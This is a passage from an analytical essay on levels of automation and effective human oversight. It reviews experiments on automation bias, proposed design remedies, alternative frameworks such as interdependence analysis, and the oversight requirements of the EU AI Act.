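But people use the levels for more than description. Parasuraman and colleagues presented their model as an "objective basis" for design decisions, and regulators increasingly ask for effective oversight. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines this as human involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) similarly defines it as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using a system. A company that reports "level 5" has not shown that its oversight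 is effective under either definition.

The 2000 model told designers to consider complacency and reliability, and a designer who followed it carefully would ask much better questions than one who just picked a number. However, the answers don't become part of the level. The software is equally reliable for Ruth and Tom, and the level is 5 for both. People can also discriminate poorly without being complacent. The pharmacist without a ward chart did everything an attentive person could do and still approved the wrong dose. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a later model, which it attributes to Wickens and colleagues, in which the degree of automation is only one of four features that influence how far people depend on an aid. The others are the aid's reliability, its transparency and the difficulty of the problem.

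The remaining defence is that training and interface design deal with checking, so the scales don't need to cover it. This is the most practical of the three, because training can teach the pharmacist's colleague why weight matters, and a better screen can show the two weights side by side. But if safety depends on the training and the screen, someone who knows only the level doesn't know how safe the system is, as the argument claims.

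Training also can't supply a missing chart or more time, and some training changes only how suspicious people are. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law should be read as requiring measures that reduce the bias, and warns that providers may otherwise have a reason to encourage people to overcorrect. It also suggests that overcorrecting may fit the purpose of oversight better than accepting too much. That is reasonable where wrong actions do much more harm than delays, but a pharmacist who has learned only to be wary will reject more correct doses along with the wrong ones.

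We also can't assume that the training and the screen have worked. *READY or Not* (2026) cites research showing that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't perform the check, and treats their success rate as something to measure or state openly as an assumption. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe how regulators must choose between simple checklists that may not work and trials that take a lot of resources. An inspector can read the boiler software's level from its specification, but to learn whether Tom can spot a wrong repair, she has to show him a mixture of right and wrong ones and count what he rejects.

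## Experiments on whether people catch wrong advice

Psychologists have tested whether people catch wrong advice since the 1990s, usually by giving them a reliable aid and then having it make a mistake. A test by Manzey and colleagues is one of the most informative because it recorded what people looked at before deciding as well as what they decided.

In their first experiment, the 56 engineering students supervised the simulated spacecraft's air supply. Occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor failed, setting off an alarm, and the student had to identify which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. The students also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so they always had to divide their attention between checking and other work.

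The readings needed for a diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the researchers had a log of how thoroughly each student had checked.

Each of three groups of 14 students had a different aid, and a fourth group worked by hand. All three aids diagnosed faults in the same way but differed in what they did next. They diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the nineteenth incorrectly.

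| Group | What the aid did | Wrong diagnoses of the nineteenth fault |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | Named the fault | 6 of 14 (42.9 per cent) |
| Diagnosis and advice | Also listed what to do | 7 of 14 (50 per cent) |
| Diagnosis, advice and action | Also did it, once the student confirmed | 5 of 14 (35.7 per cent) |

The differences between the three aids weren't significant, but the test was imprecise because the groups were small and each student saw only one wrong diagnosis. If 5 of 14 students in one group followed wrong advice, 12 of 14 in another would have to do so for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level under Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small samples). The experiment is therefore evidence against only a very large effect. Still, the students with the most automation made the fewest of these errors, so nothing here suggests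 that a higher degree of automation made them worse at catching a mistake.

Having an aid mattered much more. Nearly all the students who worked by hand correctly diagnosed the fault that the aids got wrong, so it wasn't unusually difficult. On the other faults, the aids raised the share of correct diagnoses from about 91 per cent to almost 100, a gain of 9 percentage points. When the aid was wrong, the share fell by about 36 points. By the break-even formula, the aid produces more correct diagnoses overall as long as it is wrong less than about one time in five. This assumes that all misdiagnoses do equal harm and that people wouldn't check more carefully if the aid failed that often, though they surely would.

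The students were also much better than chance at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. They rejected 24 of the 42 wrong diagnoses and hardly any of the right ones. In the 18 cases where they accepted a wrong diagnosis, they ordered the wrong repair.

### Looking without seeing

Seven of those 18 didn't check the diagnosis. The other 11 ordered the repair even though they had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so a manager who read the log would have found nothing to criticise in their checking.

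Judging by the timing of their clicks, the students who later missed the error and those who later caught it spent about the same time on each reading while the aid was right. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while the others spent no longer than usual on readings that contradicted the aid. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it were still going through the checks they had learned but had stopped paying attention to the results, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing".

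The timing doesn't prove that looking longer helps people catch the error. Someone who notices a contradiction will naturally stop to think about it, so the longer looks may be a result of catching the error. Forcing everyone to look longer might therefore not help. Some of the 11 might also have seen the contradiction and decided to believe the aid.

The researchers tested this in a second experiment, with 88 students who all used the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what they had seen. Eleven students accepted it, of whom six hadn't checked everything. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it had been much lower. The fifth student knew that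 the readings contradicted the aid but couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it.

Ordinary forgetting is unlikely to explain four out of five, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had needed. Still, these are small numbers, and people forget things within moments.

These students took the first of the three steps of a veto, which is to attend, but they didn't recognise the error. Many systems record only that first step, for instance by logging that a user opened a file or ticked a box to confirm she had read a warning. Asking her what the nitrogen flow is would be a better test, since she can't answer by clicking.

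In the first experiment, students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. Over the session, they sensibly stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, and they continued to open most of the essential ones. They completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary checks for faults they could confirm with two readings, and 93.1 per cent for faults that took three or four. For the hardest faults, which also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened, they completed 91.1 per cent.

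Most of that last drop came from the students with the most automated aid, who tended to open the readings but skip the adjustments. They were the only group that never had to operate the controls after a diagnosis, and they seem to have stopped operating them before one too. They also identified faults faster, in about 21 seconds compared with 28 for the other two aided groups. So more automation weakened checking, but only where checking was laborious. It is unclear whether this would have led them to accept more wrong diagnoses of difficult faults, because each student saw only one wrong diagnosis.

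### What people learn from a failure

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied how the aid performed before its final, wrong diagnosis. Half the students saw it make a mistake at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. The table shows how many students accepted the final diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
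| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing one failure reduced the overall error rate from about 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. The length of the reliable run made no significant difference, although Manzey and colleagues had expected people to become more careless the longer the aid kept being right. But even the long run lasted only about two hours, and they acknowledge that a laboratory can't reproduce months or years of experience with an aid.

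After the early failure, students' trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned, so measuring trust alone would have missed the lasting effect. Across the session, they made 97.4 per cent of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0 per cent among students who hadn't seen a failure.

This looks like a better ability to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, and not just more suspicion, because the students compared more evidence before accepting a diagnosis. To confirm this, we would need to know how many correct diagnoses each group rejected, which Manzey and colleagues didn't report for this experiment.

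An earlier study from the same laboratory suggests that the lesson is rather specific. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) gave 23 students an aid that sounded an alarm and named the fault. They told all the students that it might fail. For about half of them, it did fail during training, staying silent during two of the ten faults.

In the test that followed, 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned about missing alarms overlooked the first problem that the alarm failed to signal, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced them. The second time an alarm failed to sound, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, so the first group had evidently learned from its earlier mistake.

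At the last fault the alarm worked but the aid's diagnosis was wrong, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with about the same rate in both groups. Every student had already experienced at least two missing alarms, so they all had good evidence that the aid was fallible. They had learned to watch for problems when no alarm sounded, but not to question the aid's diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an experiment with the opposite training, in which students experienced wrong diagnoses. Those students then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful while the aid was silent.

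It is reasonable to trust a machine's diagnoses more than its alarms if the alarms have failed but the diagnoses have always been right. But a training programme can include only the failures that somebody has thought of. A nurse who has practised with a glucose sensor that has stopped working may be no better prepared for one that gives wrong readings.

Incomplete checking mattered more in this study than in the later ones. About four-fifths of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis hadn't opened all the relevant readings. Over the first nine faults, they opened 49 per cent of the relevant readings on average, while those who later caught the error opened 89 per cent. To reduce commission errors, a designer may therefore have to deal with both people who don't open the readings and people who open them without taking them in.

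Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The experiments support the conclusion about instructions, since the researchers had warned all these students that the aid could be wrong. The conclusion about training is fair if it means that some errors will remain, but not if it means that training is useless, since experiencing a single failure helped students in the second experiment.

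### When more automation did more harm

In two other studies, wrong advice did do more damage when the aid took over more of the decision.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for largely opposite responses, so a pilot who confuses them can make things worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also told them how to respond.

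Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those who had no aid. This drop in performance was larger with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots mostly erred by following the advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that it didn't fit.

*Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared an aid that gave people information with three that gave increasing help with the decision itself. Wrong advice made people's decisions less accurate than when they worked alone, and the drop was largest when the aid recommended a single best option.

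One possible reason Manzey and colleagues found no such difference is that their three aids all made the same mistake in the diagnosis, before the steps that only the more automated aids performed. Students saw the same false claim, and had the same readings to test it against, whichever aid they used. In the icing study, a pilot with a status display still had to work out a response, and while doing so he might notice that the aircraft wasn't behaving as the display implied. With a command display, he could skip this step.

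That would fit the idea from the 2014 meta-analysis that people become more vulnerable once the machine starts choosing actions for them. But two of the spacecraft aids also recommended actions, and their users did no worse. This may be because the right repair was almost obvious from the diagnosis, so the advice saved the students very little thinking.

The time and evidence available may also have mattered. A pilot on approach has to respond to ice quickly, and the sensations he could check the display against can be ambiguous. The students had readings that clearly contradicted the aid and could spend an extra half-minute studying them. People with no time to check may do whatever the screen makes easiest, and a command is easier to follow than a description.

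The last explanation is statistical. Sarter and Schroeder observed each pilot on many approaches, so they could detect smaller differences than an experiment with one wrong diagnosis per person could. The spacecraft experiment might have missed a small difference between the aids.

None of the experiments here separates these explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to vary how much time people have and how clearly the evidence contradicts the aid. They would also have to make the aid give a wrong diagnosis in some trials and, in others, give the right diagnosis but recommend the wrong action.

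Sarter and Schroeder advise that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable. This is good advice if status and command displays help about equally when they are right. If the command display helps much more when it is right, it might still be the better choice for an aid that is very rarely wrong.

### People and AI compared with either alone

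The researchers used simple aids in these experiments and scripted the aids' mistakes. There are more studies of people who use machine learning.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

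The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone teaches, gives two examples in its account of the research. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and the two together were right 69 per cent of the time. In another, people identifying birds from photographs scored 81 per cent alone, the AI scored 73 per cent, and together they scored 90 per cent.

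A likely reason is that judging advice about a bird takes much the same knowledge as identifying the bird. Someone who can tell two kinds of sparrow apart can see that the AI has mixed them up. But people who are barely better than chance at recognising fake reviews have no good basis for overruling a program that is right three-quarters of the time, and will often overrule it when it is right. Because the tasks are different, something other than skill may explain part of the difference in results.

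If skill is the reason, supervision could become less useful as AI improves, because AI will outperform people on more tasks. The meta-analysis already offers some support for this, and the models in it are several generations old. However, it measures the accuracy of the final decisions. A supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if she catches the few errors that do the most harm.

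### Clinicians with right and wrong suggestions

Radiologists train for years to read the same images as the AI, so they should be well placed to catch its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate on the standard scale how suspicious each mammogram looked. The researchers chose a rating to show with each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

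| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

We can roughly estimate from these figures how well the radiologists told right suggestions from wrong ones. The inexperienced group departed from a right suggestion about 20 per cent of the time, and gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion about 20 per cent of the time. If they never replaced a wrong suggestion with another wrong rating, their *d*′ would be about zero, the same as Tom's. On the same assumption, it would be about 0.2 for the moderately experienced group and 0.8 for the very experienced group.

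These are minimum estimates of how often radiologists rejected wrong suggestions. The scale has several ratings, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating, which the table counts as a failure. Even so, the least experienced readers' own judgment seems to have protected them much less than one would hope. Experience clearly helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

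Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation didn't report it.

The radiologists knew they were in a study, and almost a third of the main set of suggestions were wrong, whereas errors are usually rarer in practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which automated readings had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and a tenth of the patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. These clinicians did better than the radiologists, but a doctor can often recognise atrial fibrillation by reading the trace herself, while a suspicion rating involves more judgment.

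In a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9 per cent for the other half. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

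That figure is an average over all six cases, three of which contained planted errors. If scores fell only in those three, the loss there would have been about 28 points. The model was GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors. All the doctors had taken a course of about 20 hours on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. The course was not enough to prevent the loss, but the experiment had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the course helped.

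### Explanations and sources

The most popular remedy has been to have the AI explain its advice, in the hope that people will notice bad reasoning.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether 457 American hospital clinicians would catch wrong advice from AI. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their accuracy without AI was 73 per cent. The advice came either from a reasonably accurate model or from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it diagnose pneumonia in older patients. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, which was an X-ray with the areas that had influenced the model highlighted.

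| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gave an attentive clinician a reason to doubt it. But the explanations recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. A highlighted patch of X-ray is hard to check because it shows which area the model used but not how the model interpreted it, and a clinician can easily think of a reason why that area might matter.

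Written explanations can sound convincing enough to make people accept wrong advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, and did not help them tell the two apart.

Two other features did make people rely less on wrong answers: sources, and contradictions within the model's explanation. Both gave people something to check, since a reader can open a source to see whether it supports the answer and can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. But a model can also explain a wrong answer consistently, and then the reader has no contradiction to notice.

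### Making people answer first

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Ghanem recommends this for an operator who approves actions. The idea is that people who have worked on a case themselves will have something to compare the advice with.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two related designs, one that made people wait for the advice and one that showed it only on request. All three were meant to keep people from accepting the advice quickly. The 199 participants had to change one ingredient of a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Taken together, the designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with simply showing them the advice and an explanation.

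The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard about problems, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Low ratings are a problem for a product that has to compete for users. A hospital could make the procedure compulsory, but a doctor who resents it could type in any answer just to see the AI's.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied how 19 veterinary radiologists responded to right and wrong AI advice when looking for abnormalities in X-rays of animals. Those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. They seem to have become attached to their first answer. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, although that is when a second opinion would be most useful.

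Such a change, like telling Tom to be more suspicious, is worthwhile only if the errors avoided matter more than the right suggestions that people now reject. But the veterinary study was small, and it doesn't show that making a first judgment can never help people tell right advice from wrong. Judging first may work better if people must resolve a disagreement with the AI by looking at new evidence, such as another view of the animal, instead of just choosing between the two answers. Training with failures had a similar effect in the spacecraft experiments, where it led students to open more readings before they decided.

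## Proposals to repair or replace the levels

David Kaber, who had devised the four-function scheme with Endsley, conceded in *Issues in Human-Automation Interaction Modeling* (2018) that experiments on levels of automation had given conflicting results. He still wanted to keep the levels but describe each one much more fully. Other researchers replied in the same journal issue, and several proposed methods they preferred.

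In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) explains that he wanted each level to come with an account of how it affects the person's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. His example was the scale for cars. According to EE World Online, a trade site that summarised the exchange, his version of level 3 gives the driver more to do than SAE's does, particularly in navigating, watching the surroundings and monitoring the system. This changes the driver's role as well as adding detail, because J3016 lets a level 3 user stop watching the road.

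Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber wants to keep the levels because he finds them useful and thinks researchers shouldn't discard them until they have something better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning would at least consider discarding them. They question how useful a model can be if it predicts poorly (the dispute over the evidence is described earlier), and they think Kaber's second reason discourages people from looking for alternatives. They suspect that the concept itself is faulty, in which case finer levels won't help.

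Finer levels would also need far more data. A table of the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness at each of the six driving levels, in normal and abnormal conditions, would have 36 entries. Distinguishing four kinds of road and three degrees of driving experience would raise that to 432, and the next generation of cars could make many of them out of date. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a warning from 1985 that such data, calibrated to each new design, did not exist and "probably never will". Sheridan also doubted that function allocation could become a science. He expected people to keep designing large systems mostly by experience, art, and trial and error.

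A fuller description would have to include changes in the driver's skill, as one of Kaber's own arguments shows. He sorts road hazards into frequent minor ones that automation already handles, harder ones for which the driver must take over, and some that neither can manage. Drivers who leave the minor hazards to the car lose practice. This becomes dangerous if their skill with the harder hazards fades faster than engineers learn to automate those hazards. A driver in her fifth year with such a car may be worse at taking over than she was in her first, although the car's level hasn't changed.

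The two sides disagree less than they seem to. By 2019, Kaber was recommending the original levels for listing possible ways to divide the work at the concept stage of a design, and his more detailed levels and other researchers' methods for later stages. Jamieson and Skraaning complain that the levels don't survive beyond the concept stage. That is a strong objection to using the levels to predict performance but a weaker one to using them as labels, since an engineer who reads "level 5" still knows that the system acts only with a person's approval.

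### Airlines, drilling engineers and aircraft approval

Some airlines wrote levels of automation into their policies for pilots and later removed them. Jamieson and Skraaning quote an account of this from a 2013 report by a working group on flight deck automation for the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the flight management computer and the flight director (a display that shows how to steer) separately and in many combinations. For instance, steering by hand with the automatic throttle on is not clearly a higher or lower level of automation than using the autopilot and setting the thrust by hand. Several airlines concluded that the ordered levels they had been teaching did not exist, and they let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

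The FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-10* criticizes older policies for focusing on the automated systems, or on specified levels, instead of treating automation as a tool for managing the aircraft's path. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular for airlines, starts from the path and covers manual flying, managing automated systems, pilot monitoring, and energy management.

Dropping the levels does not solve the problem of checking. For the 2013 report, the FAA working group used notes by observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The notes suggest that crews had grown lax about cross-checking data because the data are so reliable, and the group doubted that simply requiring more checks would help. One airline described pilots who were tempted to program a departure that closely resembled the correct one. When they checked it, they were prepared to overlook the waypoint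 names because the tracks and distances looked right. In a Boeing survey that the group cites, 99 per cent of pilots considered monitoring and cross-checking important, but only 47 per cent said their recurrent training dealt explicitly with detecting and managing errors.

Jamieson and Skraaning's other example comes from a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, went through the Sheridan and Verplank levels and the Endsley and Kaber levels, which his technical group had been reviewing for five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was in the audience, asked Chapman to confirm that he had understood. Chapman replied that the levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

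The engineers' silence at one workshop is weak evidence, and the account comes from a critic of the levels. PetroWiki's eight-level list also shows that the oil industry hasn't abandoned the idea. But the silence carries some weight because these engineers had spent several meetings trying to use the levels, which most people who cite them haven't done.

The FAA's specialists don't use automation categories to approve aircraft designs either, according to *Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022). A design may have hundreds of functions, which they examine one by one, and a category would hide the details they need. To show how much the six driving levels leave out, Kaliardos, who works at the agency, starts with steering, speed, and responding to objects. Each of these functions has a normal and a fallback mode, may or may not involve assessing the surroundings, and consists of a decision and an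 action, which makes 24 parts in total. If a designer could assign each part to either the person or the machine, there would be 2²⁴ possible designs, or nearly 17 million. Most would be absurd, but six levels cannot cover the sensible ones.

J3016 also excludes automatic emergency braking, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out. Whether Uber left Volvo's braking system on or off in Tempe therefore did not affect the car's level, even though it could have greatly affected what happened to Elaine Herzberg.

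Kaliardos accepts that levels can help people describe how automation might develop. But a contributor to Technology and Society objects that the driving levels imply that progress means more autonomy, which does little to tell the public what automation is good for.

### Interdependence analysis

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, who had noticed how rarely the ten-level list mentions the human, would replace the levels with a method called interdependence analysis. It starts from the ways in which the person and the machine depend on each other to get a job done. A designer works through four steps:

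1. Break the job into subtasks, and list the knowledge, skill and information that each one requires.
2. Rate how well each party could do each subtask alone: reliably, unreliably, only with help, or not at all.
3. Rate what the other party could add. Its help may be essential, make the work more reliable, make it faster, or be impossible to give.
4. Use the ratings to work out what each party must be able to observe about the other, predict about it, and direct it to do.

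Their example is footstep planning for a humanoid robot, which has to decide where to put its feet. In the hypothetical case below, the robot is crossing rubble while a remote operator watches through its cameras. The ratings are invented.

| Subtask | Robot alone | What the operator could add | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the shape of the ground | Reliable | Nothing | Cannot do it |
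| Judge which surfaces will bear weight | Unreliable | More reliability | Unreliable |
| Choose where each foot goes | Unreliable on rubble | More reliability | Only with the robot's measurements |
| Balance and take the steps | Reliable | Nothing | Cannot do it |

The robot doesn't need the operator for measuring or balancing, so the designer can concentrate on the two middle rows. To improve the choice of footsteps, the operator must be able to observe the plan, for example as footprints drawn over the camera picture, and predict what the robot will do if she moves one footprint, since it might keep the others or replan the whole route. She also needs a way to direct the robot, such as dragging a footprint or marking a surface as forbidden.

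On the ten-level scale, this design is level 5 if the robot waits for the operator's approval, but a design whose screen only asks whether the robot may walk is also level 5. Interdependence analysis easily distinguishes the two, and it also shows the designer when the operator is unnecessary. On a flat floor, for example, the robot would choose its footsteps reliably, so it could keep walking if the radio link failed.

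An operator may have observability, predictability and directability and still lack the evidence to judge a robot's plan. Suppose a plank lies across a gap with one end on a loose brick, but looks flat and solid in both the laser measurements and the camera picture. The operator can see that the robot plans to step on the plank, knows exactly what the robot will do next, and could move the footprint with one finger. She approves the plan because she has no evidence that the brick is loose, and the robot falls.

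A careful designer might avoid this, because the first step is to identify what information each subtask requires. To judge whether a surface will bear weight, somebody has to test it, perhaps by having the robot press on the plank with one foot before it shifts its weight. The three requirements can therefore include the evidence needed for checking, if the designer makes facts about the ground observable as well as facts about the robot.

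The ratings are also the designer's estimates. A team might write "more reliability" in the operator's column because people know about planks, without counting how many bad footprints operators notice. Kaber suggests using the method again once there is a prototype, to refine the design by studying how people interact with it. The team could then do the count by showing operators some plans with bad footprints.

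### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it is a mistake to arrange the levels on a single line, because this makes it seem that a designer who wants more automation must accept less human control. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Surgical robots that help surgeons make more precise incisions |
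| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

Shneiderman argues that designers should often aim for both high human control and high automation, especially in complex, poorly understood tasks. Exceptions include airbags, which have to inflate too quickly for anyone to approve, and piano playing, which people want to do themselves.

He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. MCAS, a flight control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, relied on a single sensor. The manual didn't mention the system, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, so some jet aircraft prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

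High control and high automation can coexist partly because they apply to different functions. The surgeon chooses where to cut, and the robot carries out the movement steadily. The four-stage model could describe this as manual selection with highly automated implementation. For a single function, designers often still have to choose between them. The steam valve at the resin plant either waits for the operator's approval or it doesn't. Shneiderman's point is still useful to a designer who has been placing the whole machine at one point on a single scale, because such a designer may overlook designs that combine the two, like the surgeon's robot.

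Shneiderman's vertical axis, though, measures how much control people have, not how well they can use it. He notes that people using medical, legal and financial systems may have time to think, consult colleagues or investigate a recommendation further. As with the doctor's doubtful scan, the extra time helps only if they find new evidence.

More of his answer lies outside the two dimensions. He wants records of what a system did, benchmark tests, reviews of near misses, and independent bodies that inspect its design and operation. These can make wrong advice rarer even where the person receiving it can't tell that it is wrong.

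Shneiderman rejects the idea, which he attributes to Johnson, that computers are teammates or "co-active partners". Despite this disagreement, both approaches would lead the robot's designer to show the operator the planned footprints and let her move them.

### Interventions graded by mental effort

Herrmann describes temporary interventions, such as pausing a car that is parking itself, and gives them their own six-level scale. The scale ranks what the person does by how much planning and anticipation it takes.

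| Level | Intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause the system or reject its output | Delay one order of goods until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Take over, or change one result | Drive past a construction site by hand |
| 3 | Temporarily change data, a threshold or a rule | Have the car go slower through fine scenery |
| 4 | Change something to see what happens | Raise an alarm's threshold to see whether a needless alarm stops |
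| 5 | Change how the system will act for a future period | Reduce the garden watering for some days |
| 6 | Change several connected processes | Delay several appliances until the sun is back |

Herrmann mentions lorry drivers who turn off their automatic braking when a car cuts in from a slip road, and occasionally fail to turn it on again. A button that suspended the braking for a short, preset time would prevent it from being left off. If drivers pressed the button at every slip road, the manufacturer would know that the system needed changing.

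Level 4 could improve a supervisor's judgment. In Herrmann's example, software warns that a pump is about to fail. The plant operator has a spare ready, so she ignores the warning to find out whether the prediction is right. She might also raise the warning threshold and check old cases to see whether the software would still have given the correct warnings.

Besides looking at the correct warnings, she needs to know how many false alarms the higher threshold would have prevented. Otherwise she may only be making the software warn less often. She also needs a case where a mistake does little harm. It's reasonable to let a pump run after a warning if there's a spare beside it, but a nurse can't ignore a low glucose warning to see whether the patient loses consciousness.

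At level 1, the scale leaves out the effort of finding out that something is wrong, because Herrmann places setting goals and getting oriented before the intervention. Rejecting a recommendation therefore ranks among the easiest interventions, although discovering that it should be rejected may be the hardest thing a supervisor does. A company could score well on this scale by moving every control to the front of the screen, without making errors any easier to recognise. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them in experiments, so even their order is a hypothesis.

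### What the EU AI Act requires

European law goes further than any of these scales in stating what a supervisor must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | Mainly concerns |
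|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Ability |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Ability |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Ability |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Authority |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring it to a safe stop | Authority |

A level of automation covers much of (d) and (e) but almost nothing of the rest. Under (a), for example, the pharmacist who checks antibiotic doses would need to know that the software takes the patient's weight from the record and can't detect if it is wrong. Under (c), she would need to know whether "high confidence" on the screen means that the dose suits this patient or only that the calculation ran without errors.

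Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A hospital that replaced the pharmacist with an untrained colleague would have trouble meeting this requirement, even if the colleague had all the same controls.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, Article 14(5) adds that normally nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each caught 60 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 84 per cent. But they may well look at the same blurred photograph and miss the same false matches, so the real figure could be much closer to 60 per cent.

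These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

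The EU AI Act sets no measure of success for oversight. Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in its instructions for use, but no article requires them to declare how many of the system's mistakes the overseer catches. A provider could supply a training course, a page on automation bias and a stop button, and argue that it had "enabled" oversight, even if the overseers missed nine errors in ten.

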